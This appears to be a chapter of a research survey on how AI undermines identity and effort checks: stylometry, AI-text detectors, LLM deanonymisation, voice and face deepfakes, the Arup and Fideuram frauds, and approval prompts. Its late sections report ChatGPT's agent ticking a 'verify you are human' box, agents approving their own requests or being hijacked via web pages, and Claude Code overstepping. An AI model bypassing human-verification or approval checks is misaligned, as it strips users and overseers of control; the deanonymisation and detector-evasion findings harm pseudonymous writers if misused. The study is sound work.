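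## Writing style as a clue to the author

A liveness test needs someone in front of a camera, but the reader of an anonymous letter or an email from a hacked account has only the text. Writing habits can still point to the author. Investigators use style to show that a named person wrote a text, and editors and teachers use it to tell a person's writing from a machine's. A patient analyst could also match pseudonymous posts to the author's signed writing, and people who post under a pseudonym rely on this being too laborious for anyone to try.

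AI has so far done the most damage to the anonymity that pseudonyms provide. Models that see only a few samples of someone's writing still imitate it badly. The best detectors of AI text now very rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated, but they miss most AI text that software has rewritten to avoid detection.

### Counting common words

Stylometry means identifying an author from measurable habits of writing. Its classic tool is Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002. Delta compares how often two texts use very common words, especially articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions (*Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, 2026). Nearly every text uses these words, whatever its subject, and few writers think about how often they use them.

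"The" is so frequent that it would swamp every other word in a simple comparison. Delta therefore converts each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text is above or below the average of a reference collection. For *n* words, the distance between texts A and B is the average gap between their z-scores:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right|$$

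Suppose two people, Reed and Shaw, might have written an anonymous letter. The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets:

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Letter | Reed | Shaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (8) | 68 (+1.0) | 64 (+0.5) | 70 (+1.25) |
| and | 28 (4) | 24 (−1.0) | 26 (−0.5) | 30 (+0.5) |
| but | 5 (2) | 9 (+2.0) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

The distance from the letter to Reed is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.67, and to Shaw (0.25 + 1.5 + 2.5)/3 = 1.42. Shaw is closer on "the", but Reed has the lower Delta. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses Delta to rank candidate authors of the novel. Some candidate will always be nearest, even if none of them wrote the text, so Delta works best when the investigator has a complete list of suspects.

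Newer methods learn which writing habits distinguish authors. A neural network trained on text by many writers turns each new text into a vector, much as a voice system makes a voice print. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six such networks on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The best was a version of LUAR that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts. Its average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265.

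However, the groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the published figures imply that a threshold midway between their averages would misjudge about 11% of each group. By comparison, NIST allows face matching to accept at most one impostor in 10,000. A style match on a text this short can support other evidence but is far too weak to identify anyone on its own.

### Imitating one person

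People forged each other's style long before AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because Debbie had used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

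Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style. They tested office emails, chat messages and tweets, with instructions ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on them. They then used six verification methods to test whether the person being imitated had written the result. Nearly all the scores favoured a different author, though emails came closest to passing. The elaborate instructions worked no better than the single sentence.

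LUAR and one other neural method rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest this is probably because people repeat favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o's wording was more varied than the writing it imitated. The two networks may therefore have been detecting machine writing as well as the wrong author.

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models on 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles, chosen so that all their genuine reviews passed the LUAR threshold. For each reviewer, each model saw three of that person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product.

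| Model | Imitations that passed as the target's |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did well largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews repeated 743 sentences word for word from the samples, whereas the reviewers had repeated only 58 across their own reviews. An investigator who had the same samples could find the copying with a text search.

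These failures came from casual prompting, and a more determined forger may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which a more strategic attack with openly available models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time.

Readers can also be easier to fool than software. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading US writing programmes and three AI models imitated 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human versions for faithfulness to the author's style, with odds of about six to one. The 516 general readers showed no preference on that question.

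The researchers then trained one of the models further on each of 30 authors' complete works. Trained readers picked the AI version as more faithful about 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested a model trained this way. Verification tools may do worse against such a model if they reject imitations partly because the text reads like a machine's. Ordinary people have some protection because they have published far less than a prize-winning novelist.

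That protection is weaker for people who post a great deal. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the username and forum for each of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write comments in that account's style. They then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the imitated account for 45% of the 166 that it rated as familiar and could recognise from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither rated as familiar nor could recognise. Since one model both wrote and judged the comments, the test does not show that a friend of the account's owner would believe them.

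### How detectors of AI text work

Early detectors measured how predictable a text is. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity of the text is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gives every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text has a perplexity of 10. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine wrote the text, but it can equally suggest a person with a small vocabulary or a formulaic subject. Some later detectors correct for this by comparing probabilities from more than one model. Others are classifiers trained on large sets of human and AI texts. Pangram is one such classifier, and according to Epoch AI, a research group, its maker repeatedly retrains it on difficult human texts to reduce false alarms.

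Epoch AI compared the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 published writers and predate ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, either from a short request or after reading five passages by one of the writers.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
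| AI missed, short request | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI missed, imitating a writer | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Imitations of scientists were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed about a quarter of them or more. Zero errors on 495 human passages is still consistent with a true error rate of about 0.6%, but a much larger test also found a low rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, and the detector flagged two. It did worse outside English, catching only 71% of AI text.

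General-purpose models can now detect AI writing about as well as specialist detectors. In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* was ridiculed for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. The story's author was cleared. Desai and colleagues argue that the magazine's method became reliable within a few months. In their test on more than 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialist detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, which also contributed credits, but the company gains little from a finding that customers could use a general model instead.

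Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct. Still, detectors tested on old texts, whose human origin is certain, may look safer than they are on new ones.

### Light editing and rewriting

Many writers draft a text themselves and have a model polish it, and detectors don't classify such text consistently. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero had flagged any of the originals from 2013–15, but afterward Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For the polished abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%.

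Karr and colleagues treat this as a risk of punishing permitted help. But "light" is a generous description, because the request was for a rewrite that sounded more human, not for corrected grammar. A detector that flags the wording as a machine's is correct, though it would be a mistake to conclude that the machine also supplied the ideas. Truly small edits mostly go undetected. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector designed for AI-edited text caught 59% of the passages in one collection but only 6% of texts in which a model had polished a tenth of the sentences.

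Karr and colleagues also put the abstracts through commercial software that rewrites text to avoid detection. Fewer than 4% of the AI-written versions still triggered either detector. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless. Even so, someone who openly uses a model to improve a draft is more likely to be accused than someone who tries to hide that they used one.

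Treating uncertain verdicts as accusations can lead an institution to accuse more innocent writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false alarms for the plain "AI" label. GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

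### Who gets falsely accused

The best-known criticism of AI-text detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The flagged essays had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false alarms fell sharply.

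Later work supports the mechanism but not a general rule. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, including many from before ChatGPT. The detectors' false accusation rates on those older texts ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors based on simple word probabilities flagged nearly everything, while four that use probabilities in a more refined way flagged under 1%.

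Park and colleagues also tested a version of each manuscript that a native speaker had professionally edited. One detector's false alarm rate fell from 17% to 8% after editing, and another's rose from 20% to 27%, so editing does not reliably protect a writer from false alarms. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether non-native writers fared worse than native speakers would have. It also did not test the commercial detectors that many institutions buy. One of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

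*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has said that its detector's results differ between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

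The 2023 result is therefore a good reason to distrust detectors that rely on raw predictability, but a poor estimate of how Pangram would treat a TOEFL essay today. An average over all writers doesn't show that either. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold gives very different false alarm rates for different kinds of text, and recommends testing groups such as non-native writers separately. It also advises against deciding an individual case on a short-text detector alone. Karr and colleagues would also consider drafts, revision histories and the writer's explanation of the work.

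### Matching pseudonyms to people

Unmasking a pseudonymous writer used to take a skilled investigator many hours, so few people were worth the effort. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how far language models reduce that effort. For ethical reasons, they mostly used accounts whose owners they already knew, after removing names and links. Agents with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and named the wrong person 25 times. Their precision was 90% (the share of names given that were right), and their coverage was 67% (the share of all users correctly named).

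The researchers then ran larger tests in which a system could decline to answer. The table shows coverage at a setting where 99% of the answers were correct:

| Task | Coverage with language models | Coverage with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match one person's Reddit comments from before and after a year's gap | about a third | about 0% |
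| Match film fans across Reddit communities | 2.8% | 0% |

Film fans were hard to match because most had mentioned only a few films in both places. At 90% precision, coverage was 3% for people with one film in common and 48% for those with ten or more.

Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their coverage is probably too high for people who are. They argue that precision should carry over better. But precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. If a share *m* of the profiles have a match in the search pool, *c* is coverage, *w* is the share of matchable profiles given a wrong name, and *f* is the share of unmatchable ones given any name, then

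$$\text{precision} = \frac{m\,c}{m\,c + m\,w + (1-m)\,f}$$

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their method would find 9% of those people at 90% precision. That requires a false-match rate *f* of about one in a million or less, but the test included only 5,000 unmatchable profiles. A single false match among them would have cut precision to about 4%, so there were evidently none. However, a true rate as high as 6 in 10,000 could also produce no false matches in 5,000 profiles, and at that rate more than 98% of the names would be wrong. The test therefore doesn't establish the claim about very rare matches, though the threat to people who are in the pool is well established.

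By November, models could often name a writer from one text without searching. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, and the model named the right person for 55%. It also gave the correct username for 31% of new Reddit comments. On recent public texts, the model reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who acted only on these answers would correctly attribute about 22% of the texts.

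Models recognise people far more often when they have written a lot publicly. Fable 5.2 recognised 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but 2% by people with none. A model's own rating of how well it knew a name predicted its success better than any outside measure. Style is only part of the evidence. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of 34 recent papers when given only topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

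### Who loses, and what might protect them

The main concern in both papers is people whose safety depends on a pseudonym, such as activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse. Lermen and colleagues add that governments could trace dissidents and journalists, companies could link forum posts to customer records, and fraudsters could tailor scams. Reviewers who reject a colleague's paper risk retaliation if identified. People can also suffer when a model is wrong. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

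Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These steps would hinder searches across many accounts, but neither they nor deleting old posts can remove what a model has already learned. AI companies could monitor for misuse and train models to refuse, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because each part of identifying an author resembles ordinary summarising or searching. Refusal looks more feasible for the simple question "who wrote this?". Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when used through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when used through the company's programming interface.

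Writers can also have a model disguise their style. When Desai and colleagues tried this, Opus 5.5's success at identifying authors fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews. Well-known fiction writers gained little, because the content still revealed who they were. Detectors also often flag text that a model has reworded, so a recipient may dismiss a whistleblower's disguised message as machine-written.

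## People who watch, listen and approve

Many checks end with a person saying yes or no. A bank clerk listens to a caller, a manager looks at a face on a screen, or a customer gets a request on a phone. Researchers can measure these people's false accept and false reject rates, just as they can for a liveness test.

| Who decides | What reaches them | What a yes allows | What they mostly go on |
|---|---|---|---|
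| Call-centre worker | A voice and some personal details | Access to an account | Whether the caller sounds right |
| Finance officer | A message, call or video meeting | A transfer | Recognising a colleague, and whether the request makes sense |
| Interviewer | A face, a voice and some answers | A job and access to company systems | Whether the candidate is plausible |
| Account owner | A prompt on a screen | A login, a payment or an action by an AI agent | Remembering having asked for it |

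All four also need time to think, which a fraudster will try to deny them. In controlled tests, untrained people usually score between chance and 75% at telling real voices, faces and videos from fakes, which is too low for any of these jobs. People also approve bad requests when nobody has faked anything.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some clips were synthetic. They judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, but the typical listener made that mistake for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. Clones therefore fool human listeners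 much as they fool automatic speaker verification.

The other listeners heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each was real. Guessing would score 50%. They identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better on longer clips.

A larger test gave similar results. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and accepted 64.1% of the real voices, so as a security check they would let in 29% of impostors and turn away 36% of genuine callers. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial speech generators. The game showed hard fakes more often than easy ones, so these figures probably understate how well people would do on an even mixture. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67%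 in a player's first five rounds to 71% after 15, and levelled off after about 20.

The score on fakes had barely changed since a similar study in 2021, but the score on real voices had fallen from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret the fall as growing distrust of genuine speech. The real clips seem to have come from different collections in the two years, which could explain part of the fall, but another experiment supports their interpretation. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners called 81% of real voices human when the other clips were generic AI voices. A second group, who heard the same real voices mixed with clones, called only 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. Because good fakes make people doubt real voices, a bank that simply tells its staff to be more suspicious will turn away more genuine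 customers.

These studies used strangers' voices. A listener who knows the speaker might do better, but none of the three tested that.

### Synthetic faces

For faces, untrained people can do worse than guessing. Psychologists measure this with *d′* ("d prime"), which separates the ability to tell fakes from real items from a general habit of answering "fake". If *H* is the share of fakes that someone calls fake and *F* the share of real items that they call fake, then

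$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and 84% at about one. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of zero, and a negative value means that the fakes look more real than the real items.

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary participants caught 31% of the synthetic faces and, judging by the published figures, called nearly half of the real ones fake. Their *d′* was −0.49. One explanation for this below-chance result is that the generator produces unusually average faces, which people find familiar. Five minutes of training in typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, raised the share they caught to 51%, but their *d′* rose only to about zero, which is chance level. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability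 to recognise faces, caught 41% without training and 64% with it. Even after training, they called roughly 36% of real faces fake.

Training works better when it matches the generator. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators. Some had general training and others had training in the flaws of the generator they would be tested on. The table shows accuracy before and after training when participants judged one image at a time, with chance at 50%:

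| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Faces from the newer generators were easier to spot because they looked too polished. Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not dropped significantly.

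A clerk looking at a photograph does not know which generator might have made it, so the general column is more realistic. It shows almost no gain for GPT-5 and a loss for Stable Diffusion. Guo and colleagues also used the generators' direct output, whereas an impostor can choose the best of many images. Gray and colleagues excluded faces with hats or glasses, and StyleGAN3 often renders glasses badly. Such selection may help to explain why people did worse than guessing on StyleGAN3 in their study but scored 65% on it here.

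Knowing the face may not help people spot a fake either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports this for images of celebrities made with ChatGPT. An employer also can't pick out a few people who are good at spotting every kind of fake, since Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that skill with faces did not carry over to voices.

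### Fake video

People spot fakes somewhat better in video than in still images. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a study in which people judged still faces no better than chance, while one algorithm was right about 97% of the time. People beat the algorithms on video. According to *Is this real?*, the paper behind the article, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips. The clips came from a collection published in 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current fakes.

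In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) tested only 24 people, who correctly identified 73% of fake videos overall but 46% of a harder set. Wrong answers also took longer than right ones, so extra time does not help much if the viewer has nothing new to look at.

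None of these studies put people on a live call. A live fake has to respond to unexpected requests, which gives the viewer more evidence to judge by, but the viewer must also pay attention to the conversation.

Laboratory scores also overstate, in one respect, how well people spot fakes, because participants know to look for them and see many. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Impostors are rare at a bank, so its staff would probably miss a larger share of them than the players of a listening game.

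### Chat partners

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested whether people can tell an AI from a human in a text conversation. They had 284 participants, 126 of them undergraduates and 158 recruited online. In each of 1,023 games, one participant messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. A participant who guessed at random would pick the AI as the human half the time.

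| AI system | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The participants easily told ELIZA apart from a person, so they were paying attention. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they picked the real person only 27% of the time. As with the synthetic faces, they were responding to the wrong cues rather than just guessing. Most made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The few who said something strange to see how the other side would react did better. Ignorance was a good sign of a human, because the AI's answers often included things that most people don't know.

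Five minutes with a stranger is a short test, and a friend or an expert interviewer might do better. But GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and the participants could compare the AI side by side with a real person, an advantage that a recruiter or a user of a dating site lacks.

### Two frauds

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction. The message made the employee suspicious, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026). The employee then joined a video conference in which the company's chief financial officer seemed to confirm the request, but the faces and voices were fake. The employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (some $25 million) in 15 transfers (*Expose Your Disguise*, 2026).

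That paper also describes the voices as live conversions, in which software changes a speaker's voice during the call. Hong Kong police said in 2024 that the fraudsters had instead prepared the video in advance from public recordings. If the police were right, the meeting was more like a recording than a live conversation, and an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud.

The second case took place in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. It became public on 25 September, when the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* reported it. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) confirmed the outline with two people familiar with the matter:

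1. Fideuram's then chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction.
2. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a well-known law firm confirmed the request. The sources said the fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.
3. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, which came to €95 million and went mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

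Il Post, summarising the *Corriere*, adds that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought the voice sounded right. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then gave the account details.

The amount and the order of events are fairly well established, though Reuters' sources were anonymous and both banks declined to comment. About €53 million was recovered and some €36 million is missing, which leaves around €6 million unexplained. The role of AI is less certain, because nobody has published an analysis of the call. The fraud used a message to make the request and a call to make it believable, though headlines differ on which one deceived the chairman. Nobody can know whether he would have paid after only one of them.

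The request was also plausible for reasons unrelated to AI. Il Post reports that the message said technical problems prevented Intesa from acting itself, and that a sum near €100 million was normal for such a deal. The finance department had even less chance of noticing the fraud. Its order came from the real chairman, so even a perfect deepfake detector on its phones would have found nothing wrong.

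### Approval without deception

People also approve things too easily when nobody is impersonating anyone. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. That figure is often taken as proof that users don't read the requests, but it cannot show this alone. What matters is how differently a reviewer treats good and bad requests:

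$$\text{odds that an approved request is bad} = \text{odds before review} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad})}{\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{good})}$$

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who approves 93% of everything without reading it leaves the proportion of harmful requests among those approved at one in 100. A careful reviewer who approves 98% of harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones cuts it to about one in 500, while approving 97% of requests overall, more than the careless reviewer. A company therefore can't tell from approval rates whether people are reviewing requests, and has to insert some harmful ones and count how many get through.

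Other evidence suggests that people often don't look. When Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android users in 2012, only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app asked for during installation. In a 2013 study of browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Most certificate warnings were false alarms, so users had some reason to ignore them. Doctors also override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs.

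Even a small rate of careless approval matters when an attacker can ask many people. Microsoft has estimated that about 1% of users approve the first simple login request they receive that they didn't make. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 1,000 employees would get into about ten accounts by sending each employee one request.

Reviewers also defer to automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. A call-centre worker whose screen shows "voice matched" is in a similar position, with less training and less time. People can also lower accuracy by overruling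 a system. Gray and colleagues note that ordinary people are now worse than the best algorithms at deciding whether two photographs show the same face, and can introduce errors when they overrule them.

### When an agent answers the prompt

A confirmation prompt is supposed to give the user a chance to stop an action. An AI agent that controls the user's browser may also be able to click "confirm", and one that can read the user's email may be able to fetch a code that a bank emails. In July 2025 a user posted screenshots of ChatGPT's agent ticking a box to verify that it was human, while explaining that the step was needed to prove it wasn't a bot.

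A second check is useful only if it can reach a different answer from the first. An agent that approves its own requests will confirm its own mistake if it has misunderstood an instruction. If a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, the attacker controls both the request and the approval. In the formula above, the agent approves bad requests as readily as good ones, so the prompt no longer reduces the risk.

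The bank's records will still show that the customer received a prompt and approved it, and the bank may rely on them in a dispute over who bears the loss, even if the customer never learned that there was anything to approve. Shopping sites and banks could try to ban agents from answering prompts, but they would have to detect the agents to enforce the ban. A sounder approach is to put the prompt somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as a separate device that needs a physical touch.

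Users may also choose to give up approval prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be a better use of their attention when mistakes are easy to undo, but it doesn't work for actions that are hard to reverse, such as bank transfers.

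### Making a person's approval count

The best argument for keeping people involved is that they make different mistakes from software. For instance, a person may notice that the chief executive never writes on WhatsApp. But using a person as a second detector can stop many genuine callers. The software described earlier misjudged about 25% of clips from unfamiliar generators. If it were combined with the listeners in the game run by Müller and Choong, their errors were unrelated and either could stop a call, only about 7% of cloned voices would get through, but 52% of genuine callers would be stopped too. A person adds more by judging whether the request makes sense, which the audio detector does not check.

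That judgment needs attention, so a reviewer should face fewer decisions. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer, where it could do little damage, cut permission prompts by 84%. The company later added a mode in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewing model does not see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Fatigue doesn't affect the model, but a 17% miss rate is too high for irreversible actions.

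Reviewers should also put more effort into decisions when more is at stake. In the face study by Gray and colleagues, trained participants took almost twice as long per face as untrained ones, and among ordinary participants, the slower ones did better. Extra time is more useful if the reviewer spends it gathering information.

A reviewer has to check a request against a source that the person making it doesn't control. The chairman of Fideuram had a message, a phone call and emails that all agreed, but the same fraudsters were behind all three, so the second and third added almost nothing to the first. If the three had been independent, each with a one-in-ten chance of being fake, all of them would be fake only once in 1,000 times. One call to the chief executive on a number the chairman already had would have been more useful than all three, and so would a second approver who checked the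 request separately instead of relying on the first approver's word.

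## Written work and survey answers as proof of effort

Employers, examiners and pollsters rarely watch people work, so they infer effort from the result. A cover letter that discusses the specific job suggests that the applicant thought about it, and coherent survey answers suggest that someone read the questions. AI can now produce both without that effort, so the inference can be wrong.

### Why a costly letter is informative

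The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973, using education as the example. Suppose a freelance job is worth $100 to whoever wins it, and a letter that deals with the details of the job raises an applicant's chance by ten percentage points. Sending such a letter is then worth $10. Someone who knows the field can write it in a few minutes, at a cost in time and trouble of $3. Someone who doesn't must first work out what the job involves, which costs $15. The suitable applicant writes the letter and the unsuitable one sends something generic. If *G* is the gain from a good letter and *c* the cost of writing it, the letter separates the two groups when

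$$c_{\text{suitable}} < G < c_{\text{unsuitable}}$$

If AI cuts both costs to ten cents, both fall below $10 and everyone sends a good letter.

When AI lets nearly every applicant send a good cover letter, an employer learns almost nothing from the letters. Suppose 20% of applicants are suitable, and without AI, 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of the rest send good letters. Two thirds of the good letters then come from suitable applicants. If AI raises the rate to 95% in both groups, that share falls to 20%, the same as picking an applicant at random.

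### Cover letters since ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where clients post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored a large sample of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how specifically they addressed the job.

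Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was $149. By mid-2024, the same improvement was equivalent to a $15 price cut. Proposal scores varied more than before, but clients gave the differences less weight.

They had good reason to. In the earlier period, the longer a freelancer spent on a proposal, the higher it scored, and hired freelancers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Freelancers took an average of only a minute and a half from opening the advertisement to applying, which is why AI could replace that effort so easily. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the proposal at a click. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score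 lower. Freelancers who spent more time still tended to do better work, but clients could no longer tell from the text how much time they had spent.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications and a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in vocabulary between letter and advertisement. The table shows how the link between each feature and a callback, meaning a private chat with the client, changed after the launch:

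| Feature | Change in its link with callbacks |
|---|---|
| Tailored letter, all applications | −52% |
| Tailored letter, written with the tool | −70% |
| Tailored letter, written without the tool | −36% |
| Tailored letter, client had hired recently | −51% |
| Tailored letter, client had not | −28% |
| Freelancer's reputation score | +22% |

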